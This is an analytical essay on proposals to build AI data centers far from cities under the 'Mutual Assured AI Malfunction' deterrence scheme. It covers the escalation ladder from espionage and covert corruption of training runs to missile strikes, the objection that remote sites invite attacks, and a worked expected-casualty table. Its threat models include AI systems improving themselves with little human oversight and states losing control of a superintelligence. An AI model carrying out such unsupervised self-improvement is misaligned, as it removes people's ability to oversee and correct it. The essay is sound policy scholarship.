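# Proposals to Build AI Data Centers Far from Cities to Limit Civilian Harm in War

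## The proposal and the deterrence scheme it belongs to

Remote siting means placing large AI data centers far from population centers, so that an attack on them harms few bystanders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommended it to governments as one of several measures to keep a contest over advanced AI from growing into a wider war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They published the paper in March 2025 and revised the longer "expert version" in April.

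*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the recommendation in one short paragraph, under the heading "Build Datacenters in Remote Locations". It says that during the nuclear era the superpowers deliberately put missile silos and command facilities far from major population centers. It calls this principle city avoidance and applies it to large AI data centers, so that an attack on one would not catch a city in the crossfire. The Cold War record is messier than this analogy suggests. The paragraph doesn't specify a distance, a limit on how many people may live nearby or who should pay. The executive summary repeats the advice in half a line but applies it to "AI infrastructure", a broader term that could include power plants as well as data centers.

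The passage is brief and makes sense only as part of a deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The claim is that rivals will sabotage any project that threatens them with AI dominance, and that knowing this deters each of them from starting one.

### Why a rival would want to stop an AI project

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that built such a system and kept control of it would have something like a workforce of superhuman scientists and engineers. It could then field new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. If the state lost control of the system, every other country would be in danger, including its allies. Rivals have reason to fear the project in both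 cases, and promises of peaceful intent would not reassure them much. In the paper's example, Russia would take no solace in American assurances.

The fear is sharper because a lead might open up quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. They argue that this could put a country that is only months ahead out of reach. The speed of a recursion matters a great deal to the scheme because rivals need time to respond. David Abecassis, one of the scheme's critics, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave them no time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Both are forecasts about a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish.

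*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence will act against the project, because it has the means to damage it and strong reasons to do so. Every government can work this out, so each should expect its own attempt at dominance to be sabotaged, and should therefore hold back. The paper compares this to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first because the other could still destroy it in reply. It regards mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as the default condition, which arises without a treaty, though it needs care to last.

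The deterrence scheme is partly a prediction and partly advice. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents the core of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals with cyberattacks on data centers, or even with strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training requires. In the paper's question-and-answer section, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks, but they want states to be able to carry them out. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that members of the group published the week the paper was released, urged the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of adversaries' AI programs.

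### From espionage to missiles

An escalation ladder is a series of hostile steps in order of severity. The MAIM ladder starts with espionage to find out what a rival is building and where. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with a model's training so that it fails or performs badly, ideally without anyone noticing the attack. If that proves too limited, a state may turn to overt cyberattacks, for instance on the chips' cooling systems or a nearby power plant. The fourth step is kinetic attack, meaning the use of physical weapons, and the only targets named at this step are data centers. The last step is broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

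Hendrycks and colleagues call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary" because they expect the lower rungs to be enough. The TIME op-ed mentions only cyberattacks on data centers and does not discuss siting.

Remote siting does little to protect civilians on most rungs of the escalation ladder. Espionage and corrupted training runs do not harm people living nearby, wherever the data center is. Broader hostilities put cities at risk even if the data center is far away. Distance mainly protects people from kinetic attacks on data centers, and the proponents doubt that states will need to go that far. Remote siting is still a reasonable precaution against an unlikely but very bad event. It may not help if states launch overt cyberattacks on power plants, which the proponents name as possible targets. A plant that supplies a remote data center may also supply a town, and moving the data center does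 not change who loses power when the plant goes down.

The idea of bombing data centers is older than MAIM. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 essay for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide agreement to end all large training runs, including those by governments and militaries. He wanted states to track every sale of GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computation. If a country outside the agreement assembled a large cluster of them, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Data Center Dynamics used the phrase as a headline, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, and critics accused him of calling for violence. In a reply that a forum user reposted as *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he said he had meant conventional weapons and never the first use of nuclear ones. He added that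 a country such as Russia should not come to believe that a nuclear threat would make the allies back down from a conventional strike.

Yudkowsky's threat and the one in MAIM both target data centers. Yudkowsky wanted treaty members to enforce a ban against outsiders, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues describe rivals who deter each other without a treaty.

More recent writing keeps the same order of steps. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026) reported that the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes had considered what the United States should do if China were first to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human reasoning. He put infiltration and cyberattack ahead of bombing because cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Although the headline presents bombing as his recommendation, he called physical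 attack the final and most dangerous option.

### What a large AI data center is

A large AI data center mainly houses thousands of AI chips that train or run advanced models, while a general cloud data center mostly hosts workloads such as company records, websites and payment systems. The AI sites are unusually large. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reported estimates from researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, who studied eleven frontier sites in the United States and China. Project Rainier, which Anthropic and Amazon run in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, most of the output of a typical nuclear reactor. OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts.

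A rack of AI accelerators consumes between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Older data centers cannot run such racks without being rebuilt, so an owner who loses an AI data center cannot simply move its work to ordinary server space.

Developers use the chips to train models and to serve users. Training a model takes thousands of chips working on a single calculation for weeks or months. The chips must constantly exchange results, so developers put many of them in one place. To serve users, the developer runs copies of the finished model, and each request needs only a few chips. Copies can run at many sites, so losing one site reduces capacity without ending the service. Losing a training site interrupts the project, although the developer can resume if it has stored copies of the partly trained model elsewhere and finds enough chips.

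A rival who fears superintelligence may worry about data centers that serve chatbots as well as those that train models, because the same chips can do either job. Running a fleet of AI systems that do autonomous research, the activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, uses hardware in much the same way as serving a chatbot to many users. An outside observer who measures electricity and heat could not easily tell the two apart.

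Hiding such a site is much harder than disguising its purpose. It needs a grid connection or its own power plant, it gives off a lot of heat, and, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, satellites can see it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centers are so big and hot that burying them beyond the reach of conventional weapons would be very difficult. Their fixed locations have already mattered in war, when Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Remote siting does not conceal a data center, and it is not meant to under MAIM, which depends on each side being able to find the other's projects.

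### The measures that go with remote siting

Hendrycks and colleagues list the siting proposal among several measures for keeping MAIM stable. They want states to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to refrain from fortifying data centers. They model this on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses, on the reasoning that a side safe from retaliation would be more tempted to strike. A state that hardened its data centers would signal that it meant to finish its project whatever other states did.

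The proposal also includes inspections, since a state that can threaten a rival's project can demand to look inside it. Under the proposal, AI systems might do some of the checking, reporting whether a site obeys agreed limits without exposing the owner's code. Inspections would also help states tell destabilizing projects apart from data centers that only run consumer services. A state that cannot tell them apart may attack both.

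The advice to build data centers far from cities complements the advice not to fortify them. Leaving them unfortified deliberately exposes them to attack, and remote siting keeps civilians away from any attack that might follow. A state that followed only the advice against fortification would leave an exposed target near its own citizens.

MAIM's proponents have not emphasized siting consistently. *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, from the Center for AI Safety, lists it as one of three requirements for a stable regime, along with clear escalation protocols and transparency. Its stated purpose there is to keep attacks from escalating into broader conflicts, a more ambitious aim than sparing cities from the crossfire. Six months later, when Hendrycks and Khoja defended MAIM against its critics, they listed escalation ladders, talks on redlines, restraint in hardening, and verification, but not siting.

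### Denial, punishment and credibility

Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence as shaping others' perception of risk to influence their behavior. Strategists distinguish two kinds. Deterrence by denial means persuading an opponent that the forbidden act will fail, for example by building a strong air defense. Deterrence by punishment means persuading an opponent that, even if the act succeeds, the punishment will outweigh the gain, for example by threatening to destroy the opponent's cities.

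MAIM mostly works by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that, unlike nuclear deterrence, it relies not on retaliation but on a rival disabling the project before it is finished, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear program. The TIME op-ed had made this less clear by warning that a destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation", which suggests deterrence by punishment.

The difference exposes a weakness that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, have pointed out. If the penalty for racing is losing the AI program, and complying also means giving it up, a determined state loses little by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against such a state, because the racer has to spend heavily on protecting itself, which slows it down, and pressing on despite warnings reveals its intentions to everyone else. The reply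 is reasonable, but it describes a way to delay and expose a determined racer more than a way to deter one.

A threat must also be credible, meaning that the threatened state believes the other side can and will carry it out. Threats that would ruin both sides are hard to make credible. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls the economist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, but each can raise the risk that a fire starts by accident, which Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance." A threat to wreck a building full of chips, with few people near it, is easier to believe because it would cause much less destruction.

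Nuclear strategists also sort threats by target. Counterforce targeting aims at an enemy's weapons and military sites, while countervalue targeting aims at its cities and economy. An AI data center has features of both kinds of target. A strike on one resembles counterforce if it is training a system that a rival regards as a weapon, but the data center is also an expensive part of the civilian economy and may be serving millions of customers at the time. Location affects how much of the damage falls on bystanders. A missile that hits an isolated campus kills mainly the people who work there, while the same missile aimed at a suburban campus could kill many people who have nothing to do with AI, whatever the attacker intended.

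## The case for building AI data centers far from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues gave an analogy for remote siting but very little argument, and they do not seem to have written a fuller defense since. Their longest explanation is one answer in a podcast from the legal outlet Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). The host, Kevin Frazier, asked why countries should move data centers out of urban areas. Hendrycks replied that states want their threats of sabotage to be credible but also "minimally escalatory". He said an attacker could disable a data center's power plant instead of using missiles, but that the attack would be much more provocative if the plant also supplied a city.

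Elsewhere, the proponents give the idea a line or less. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post that announced the paper, repeats the executive summary's advice without giving a reason. A critical essay in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives the idea more prominence than its proponents did. It lists rural data centers, which a rival could target "without civilian casualties", among MAIM's four main areas.

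Taken together, these remarks and the rest of the MAIM literature support an argument in five steps:

1. Large AI data centers may become targets, because a state that fears a rival's superintelligence has strong reasons to stop the project.
2. Their owners cannot reliably defend them.
3. Since a government cannot rule out an attack, it should make sure that few people live near the target.
4. An attack that kills few people is easier to keep limited, because the government that suffers it is under less pressure to hit back hard.
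5. A government can do this on its own territory without a treaty, and its citizens are safer even if no rival follows.

According to Bloomberg's *Canada Has Answer to Energy Needs in AI Race, Ex-Google CEO Says* (2025), Schmidt told a TED audience that bombing an opponent's data centers was a real possibility, and that such conversations were already taking place "around nuclear opponents". Hendrycks was more cautious, telling Frazier that he was describing a possible future and did not believe Chinese officials were thinking about this.

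Some sympathetic readers doubt that governments would actually strike AI data centers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that states have rarely launched preventive strikes, even when these would have made strategic sense. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear program. But a government has to approve a site years before it knows how rivals will behave, so even a modest chance of attack may justify some extra cost.

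Hendrycks and Khoja argue that data centers are hard to defend, citing lax security, fragile chip supply chains, and the difficulty of burying a data center. Fixing all of these problems would take a long time and slow a developer down relative to its competitors. Air defenses might still protect a campus from missiles or drones, but the case for building far from cities holds as long as those defenses are unreliable. Even if they stopped nine missiles out of ten, the tenth could kill people living nearby.

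### What distance would achieve

The most certain benefit is that fewer bystanders would die if an enemy attacked a data center. This holds whether or not MAIM works as a theory of deterrence, including in an ordinary war unrelated to superintelligence.

A less certain benefit is that the attacked government would feel less pressure to retaliate. Hendrycks wants sabotage to be "more surgical", so that a plan to disable AI projects does not become one that kills people. The benefit is plausible because a government that has lost only a building has much more room to protest, bargain or damage something of similar value in return than one that has lost hundreds of citizens.

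Mowshowitz accepts that siting data centers far from cities is a way to leave room for limited escalation, and he contrasts it with groups that hide military targets inside civilian infrastructure and use the people there as shields. But he thinks firing missiles at a lot of data centers would probably lead to full-scale war, perhaps even nuclear war. Even if few people died, the attacked state would have reason to retaliate, because it would have lost billions of dollars' worth of hardware on its own soil and possibly the lead it was relying on for its security. Schmidt himself warned in his TED appearance that steps of this kind could end in a "horrific global outcome".

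Remote siting might also help separate frontier projects from everyday services. If developers did their most advanced work at isolated campuses while payment systems and hospital records stayed elsewhere, a rival could more easily tell the two apart and hit one without the other. This is the weakest of the benefits, because distance alone would not produce it. Operators often run different customers' computing, or different kinds of computing, in the same building or campus (colocation), and the advice to build far from cities does not rule this out.

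Commercial developers are also moving to empty land for their own reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Schmidt's new company, Bolt Data & Energy, had partnered with Texas Pacific Land, which owns 882,000 acres in West Texas. Bolt wants to supply land, power and water to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud networks. Schmidt told Fortune that energy was the main constraint on scaling AI. Hyperscalers sell ordinary cloud services as well as AI computing, so a desert campus could house both, and a rival could not assume that everything there was a frontier project. To distinguish the two, a government would have to make operators keep them apart, which it could do at any distance from a city.

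### What each scheme leaves exposed

Under mutual assured destruction, the superpowers protected their nuclear weapons but left their people exposed. They put missiles in hardened silos and submarines so that enough would survive a first strike to retaliate, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted the defenses that might have shielded cities. Neither side could disarm the other, so neither had to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its arsenal.

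Under MAIM, states would do the reverse, leaving their AI computing exposed and keeping their populations away from it. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other", and they think a secret race in heavily hardened facilities would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation.

Proponents consider it safer to leave data centers exposed to attack because this gives both governments time, whereas an exposed missile tempts both sides to act first. The enemy wants to destroy the missile, and the owner wants to launch it before that happens. Nobody can launch a half-trained model. A rival that knows it could still disable the project next month can watch, complain and negotiate in the meantime. If the owner starts to fortify the site, the rival has to think about attacking while it still can.

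That reasoning gets weaker if the armed forces also depend on the computing. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, the competitiveness part of the same strategy recommends AI-enhanced weapons, intelligence systems and AI-assisted command. If those systems ran on an exposed campus, an attack on it would damage the owner's ability to fight, and the owner might see it as the start of a war. A state could run its military systems on separate, protected computers, but rivals would then have to believe that those computers were not being used for a secret superintelligence project.

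MAIM also leaves nuclear arsenals in place, so cities that are safe from a strike on a data center remain exposed to nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks uses "city avoidance" in two senses. In the paper, it means that the superpowers placed their own missiles and command facilities away from cities. In the podcast, it means that they came to aim their weapons at each other's military bases instead of at cities. Building data centers in remote areas copies only the first practice, because a host government chooses where to build but doesn't control where an enemy aims. Remote siting can keep civilians away from a target, but protecting them still depends on the attacker hitting only that target.

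### The desert compound

The same paper criticizes an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, in which the government would gather researchers and computing power in a desert compound and race for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the compound would be visible to satellites and that a rival could attack it preemptively. Yet they also advise governments to build large data centers in remote places and leave them unfortified, which would make those sites just as easy to see and attack.

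The two passages are consistent because they concern different aims. If rivals can see a project and stop it, a state seeking a monopoly fails, but a stable standoff depends on rivals having that ability. In the podcast, Hendrycks objects to secrecy and ambition, not location. He says that nobody could hide a trillion-dollar data center in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. He also thinks that moving AI researchers to a desert, or requiring security clearances for all of them, would make companies lose their workforce. Remote siting avoids this problem because the researchers can stay in the city and connect to the machines over a network.

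However, a huge new campus in the desert looks much the same to a rival's satellites whether the government chose the site to spare a city or to prepare a bid for dominance. If a government moved all its frontier computing there at once, it could cause the alarm that MAIM is meant to calm. Inspections would help, but they need cooperation from both sides. So a government can move its data centers without an agreement, as the argument claims, but it may need one to convince a rival of its reasons.

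Schmidt has forecast, but not recommended, a future that looks more like the compound. Data Center Dynamics' *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt envisions nation-state nuclear-powered supercomputers surrounded by machine guns* reports that he told the magazine Noema he suspected the United States and China would each end up with a few extremely powerful computers on army bases, with their own nuclear power source and surrounded by barbed wire and machine guns. These defenses stop intruders but do little against missiles, so such a base could still be as vulnerable as MAIM requires. A rival would, however, have good reason to see a computer on an army base as a military project.

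### What the case assumes

The expected number of bystander deaths depends on how likely an attack is and how many bystanders it would kill. Building data centers far from cities reduces the deaths per attack, and the argument for it assumes that the likelihood of attack stays the same. Critics of low-casualty targets reply that a strike is more tempting when it would kill fewer people. If they are right, the increased likelihood of attack would cancel part of the benefit, or in the worst case all of it.

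The argument also assumes that most of the harm is location-bound, falling on people who live near the target. Hendrycks's own example does not fit this well. If an attacker disables a shared power plant, residents who lose electricity suffer service harm, the loss of something they rely on, which distance alone does not prevent. His example supports giving data centers separate power, which remote sites may or may not have. Customers would also lose the data center's computing wherever it was built.

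The case assumes that an attacker would use conventional weapons and strike only the data center. A conventional warhead does most of its damage within a few hundred meters, so even a moderate distance protects a town, but fallout from a nuclear weapon can travel hundreds of kilometers. A conventional strike on a campus with its own reactor, like the ones Schmidt imagined, might also release radioactive material. Distance would then matter more, but the safe distance would be much greater than for a warhead alone, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not suggest one. If the strike led to the full-scale war that Mowshowitz fears, cities would come under attack however far they were from a data center.

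## The objection that remote sites are easier to threaten and strike

Remote siting makes an attack on a data center less deadly, which may make one more likely. A government deciding whether to fire missiles at another country's data center has to weigh retaliation, the reaction of other countries and the deaths of uninvolved civilians. Those deaths may be enough to stop it if the data center is in a suburb, but a strike in a desert would kill few such people. The attacker's threats are then easier to believe and more tempting to carry out. The temptation is just as strong when the attacker has misread what the host country is doing.

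Nobody seems to have published this objection explicitly about data centers. It is an inference from deterrence theory, and the closest published remarks make a slightly different point. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends remote sites because rivals could sabotage them "with less loss of life and lower escalation risk". He recommends this only to readers who prefer MAIM to an American race to superintelligence. He gives those who prefer the race nearly the opposite advice, which is to harden data centers, invest in spreading training across many sites, and commit the United States to severe retaliation. Fear of escalation is also the first reason he lists for doubting that China would attack American AI projects at all, and that reason is weaker if remote siting lowers the risk of escalation.

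*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a LessWrong post about a quantitative model of strikes on AI computing, argues that China would be much more likely to attack if destroying a handful of data centers were enough. China could present a small strike as a limited action and pair it with negotiations, and the United States would find full-scale retaliation harder to justify. The argument is about the number of targets, but a strike that kills few people would have the same advantages for China.

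### Credibility and temptation

Supporters of MAIM can welcome this, because the scheme works only if states believe each other's threats. Mowshowitz thinks one of the main ways it could fail is that the threat is "real but not believed". Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give several reasons a state might doubt the threat. Governments now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. The attacker also has to fear retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike would probably provoke it more. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

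Remote siting slightly reduces doubt that a rival would carry out its threat, since a strike with few bystanders is easier to order. If the host believes the threat and holds back, there is no strike. The critic is concerned with cases where the host goes ahead anyway, or holds back but the rival doesn't realize it.

Such mistakes are likely because a rival would have to act on poor information. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, compares the problem with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test. British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the explosion in paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. The article predicts that there will be no comparable physical evidence when a developer first deploys a superintelligence.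 Rivals could therefore miss the deployment, or believe one had happened when it had not.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how a mistaken belief about a data center could lead to a strike. One state wrongly believes that its opponent is training the most advanced AI system so far there, perhaps because the opponent has started to hide its work. To uphold deterrence, the state considers firing missiles at the building, which risks nuclear escalation. The example does not mention who lives nearby, but that could affect how long a leader hesitates. An adviser who is only 60 percent sure of the intelligence will probably face harder questions if thousands of people live next to the target.

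Rehman and colleagues at RAND made a related criticism, warning that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that measures such as inspections would reduce it. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a whole, but it doesn't help a government decide where to put its data centers. The race goes on wherever they are built, and an attacker risks less by acting on a false alarm about a remote site.

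### Hostages and tripwires

The idea that endangered civilians can keep the peace comes from nuclear strategy. Thomas Schelling developed it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). Rulers once exchanged hostages to guarantee a treaty, and Schelling observed that nuclear weapons let each superpower hold the other's whole population hostage without moving anyone. He concluded that weapons able to kill only people were in one respect safer than weapons able to destroy missiles, because their owner had no reason to strike first. By this reasoning, a policy that protects civilians can also remove a reason for caution.

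Schelling's hostages restrain their own government, which is afraid of losing them, whereas people living near a data center would restrain an attacker afraid of the consequences of killing them. The American garrison in West Berlin, which Schelling also discusses, is a closer parallel. The garrison was far too small to stop the Soviet army, but Schelling argued that Washington would have had to respond if its soldiers were killed. Strategists call such a force a tripwire.

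Residents near a data center could also deter an attack, because their deaths would put pressure on the host country to retaliate. Supporters of remote siting want to reduce that pressure, but an attacker that expects a mild response has less to fear.

### The disputes over usable nuclear weapons

Governments argued for decades over nuclear weapons designed to do less damage. The neutron bomb releases more of its energy as radiation, and less as blast and heat, than an ordinary nuclear weapon of the same power. American planners wanted it for use against Soviet tank crews in West Germany, where ordinary warheads would have flattened the towns NATO was defending. Supporters said Moscow would be more likely to believe that NATO would use neutron warheads, while opponents said they would make it easier for a president to start a nuclear war. After protests in Europe, Jimmy Carter postponed production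 in 1978. Ronald Reagan ordered it in 1981 but kept the weapons in the United States.

In 1993 Congress acted on the opponents' worry by barring research that could lead to new warheads below five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It lifted the ban ten years later. In 2018 the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review proposed a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles. The Pentagon worried that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon in a regional war, expecting the United States to back down because its own warheads were too destructive to use in reply. It claimed that a smaller American warhead would correct this impression and so make nuclear war less likely. Critics said it would make nuclear war more likely by encouraging leaders to think they could keep one small. The Navy had deployed the warhead by early 2020, and nobody has used it, which is consistent with both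 views.

Both sides in these disputes largely agreed that a less destructive weapon makes a threat more believable. They disagreed about whether leaders would then carry out the threat more often, and remote siting raises the same question.

The comparison is imperfect, though. Buying a low-yield warhead makes a state's own threats more believable, whereas moving its data centers makes its rival's threats more believable. A government might accept that because the move could save lives, or because it expects its rival to move its data centers too. The taboo against using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945, may also restrain leaders even when a warhead would kill few people. Conventional missiles carry no such taboo, so concern about civilian deaths may account for more of the restraint on using them.

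### An illustrative calculation

The strength of the objection depends on how much of the harm distance can prevent. In a hypothetical case, a strike on a data center near a city causes 10,000 deaths because of its location and another 50,000 that would occur wherever it stood. Those 50,000 could come from the loss of the data center's services or from a wider war. A 1 percent chance that the strike sets off a war that kills five million people would account for all 50,000 as expected deaths.

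Expected deaths are the chance of a strike multiplied by the deaths a strike would cause. Suppose a strike on a data center near a city would cause 10,000 deaths that depend on its location and 50,000 that do not. If the chance of a strike is 1 percent, expected deaths are 600. At a remote site where the location-dependent deaths fall to 200, a strike would cause 50,200 deaths, so expected deaths would reach 600 again if the chance of a strike rose to about 1.2 percent. With these figures, moving the data center reduces expected deaths only if it raises the chance of a strike by less than about a fifth.

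If a strike causes no deaths that would occur wherever the site was, the chance of a strike can rise much more before the remote site loses its advantage. Expected harm near the city is then 100 deaths, and a strike on the remote site kills 200, so the chance of a strike could rise fifty-fold, from 1 percent to 50 percent.

| Deaths that do not depend on location | Expected deaths near the city at a 1% chance of a strike | Deaths from a strike on the remote site | Chance of a strike at which the benefit disappears |
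|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 110 | 1,200 | 9.2% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 10,200 | 2.0% |
| 50,000 | 600 | 50,200 | 1.2% |

The figure of 10,000 favors remote siting, since a few conventional missiles aimed at a suburban campus would probably kill far fewer people. If they killed 500 and the other numbers in the last row stayed the same, the benefit would disappear once the chance of a strike reached about 1.006 percent. Supporters would object that the example keeps the risk of a wider war fixed, when lowering that risk is one of their aims. If remote siting cut the 50,000 deaths to 25,000, and the 10,000 figure were kept, the chance of a strike could rise to about 2.4 percent before the benefit disappeared.

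Better deterrence might also lower the chance of a strike, but the chance can rise if the rival becomes more willing to strike. Suppose that near the city there is an 8 percent chance that the host starts a project its rival finds intolerable, and a 2 percent chance that the rival wrongly believes it has. If the rival strikes in one such case out of ten, the overall chance of a strike is 1 percent. Suppose that moving the data center away from the city makes the rival twice as willing to strike. The threat is then more believable, and the chance that the host starts the project halves to 4 percent. The chance of a strike on a real project stays at 0.8 percent. The chance of a strike on a false alarm doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, because a host that has already held back can't prevent a false alarm by holding back further. The total rises to 1.2 percent, almost exactly the level at which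 the benefit disappears in the table's last row. Nobody has estimated the real numbers, and small changes in them would change the result a good deal.

### What else holds an attacker back

The objection assumes that people living near a target restrain an attacker, but often they don't, as the bombing of cities in many wars shows. Some attackers want targets whose loss civilians will feel. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* (2026), argue that Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf that year punished American companies and the regional organizations that relied on them, and threatened further punishment. Having people living nearby would not have defeated either purpose. However, Iran was not trying to stop a superintelligence project, and a state that only wanted to disable one would have more reason to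 avoid killing bystanders.

Fear of retaliation may deter an attacker much more than the prospect of civilian deaths. If so, moving a data center changes the attacker's decision only slightly, unless a less deadly strike also provokes less retaliation. The attacker also has to gain something worth the risk. The model in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates how much an attack would delay a state's progress to superintelligence by subtracting the destroyed computing from forecasts of computing power and software progress. In the model, destroying even 90 percent of a country's present AI computing hardly delays superintelligence if the country keeps building, because each year's new chips outweigh the earlier stock. Attacks on chip factories cause longer delays, but mainly if they come early, when there is less evidence to justify them.

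The post concludes that an attacker would have to hit several dozen sites to gain a few years. Remote siting would therefore reduce civilian deaths across the whole campaign only if most of those sites were remote. It would not move the chip factories, many of which are in Taiwan. Destroying one isolated campus would achieve little, though it might be a tempting target. A government that accepts the model would therefore have less reason to attack, although a frightened government might strike anyway to gain a few months.

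A limited strike could also replace a larger war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If such a state could destroy an isolated campus instead, remote siting might lead to more small strikes but fewer large wars, as long as the strikes stayed small.

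### Putting civilians near the target on purpose

If nearby civilians deter attacks, a government could protect its data centers by keeping them in cities. Mowshowitz notes that some countries and armed groups have shielded military targets this way. In 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Saddam Hussein's government detained foreigners and held some at military and industrial sites to discourage bombing. It released them in December, a few weeks before the air campaign began, so it is unclear whether their presence would have prevented the bombing.

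A commenter replying to the social media user monsieuricon wondered whether companies plan data centers near homes for the same reason. There is no evidence that they do. Vogt and Kollars report that developers plan 67 percent of new American facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

Using civilians to deter an attack is objectionable even if it works. The residents bear a risk they have not agreed to, and the government gains from their danger. The law of war also prohibits using civilians to shield a military target. A critic of remote siting does not have to endorse any of this. Leaving an existing data center in a suburb because moving it is expensive is different from putting it there as a shield, and a critic could favor protecting the residents in other ways. But someone who opposes remote siting only because it removes a deterrent is relying on those residents being in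 danger, whoever put them there.

### Whether missiles stay the last resort

Hendrycks and colleagues expect missiles to be unnecessary, so they can reply that the objection concerns a small change in a small risk. But if the risk of a strike is small, the benefit of remote siting is smaller too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that missiles may not remain a last resort. Developers of the most advanced systems are likely to tighten their security as the stakes rise, and they may use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in their software. Better surveillance could also make human sabotage harder. If cyberattack and sabotage stopped working, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call dangerously unstable. It is uncertain whether AI will help defenders more than hackers, so this may not happen.

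To avoid that future, Delaney advises supporters of MAIM that AI developers should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see more of their projects, sabotage them by computer and have less reason to use missiles. Developers have strong reasons to refuse, since weaker security also makes their models easier to steal. But a government that secured its AI software thoroughly and moved its data centers to the desert would block less violent sabotage while making a missile strike easier.

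## Other ways to protect civilians from strikes on AI data centers

A government that accepts the objection to remote siting could try to protect civilians in other ways. It could separate the computing that a rival fears from the computing that ordinary customers use, so that a strike on one spares the other. It could make its AI industry resilient enough that a strike would achieve little. Or it could try to remove the reason for a strike, through pledges or through limits that apply much earlier. Researchers have proposed all of these, mostly to prevent war or to police treaties, and they say little about the people who live near a data center.

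### Keeping AI chips out of ordinary data centers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) contains the clearest proposal for separating AI data centers from other facilities. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Under its "No data center colocation" measure, operators would put AI chips in data centers used only for AI, and no AI data center would be on a sensitive military site.

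Their reasons concern inspection and enforcement. Inspectors might judge what a site is doing partly from the power it draws, and other power-hungry work in the same building would make this harder to judge. Governments could also restrict the AI chips without disrupting unrelated customers. This second reason is close to an argument for protecting civilians, because a bank whose records are stored elsewhere loses nothing when inspectors or missiles shut down an AI site. The rule about military sites exists because inspectors on a base might see secrets. It would exclude the army-base supercomputers that Schmidt expects.

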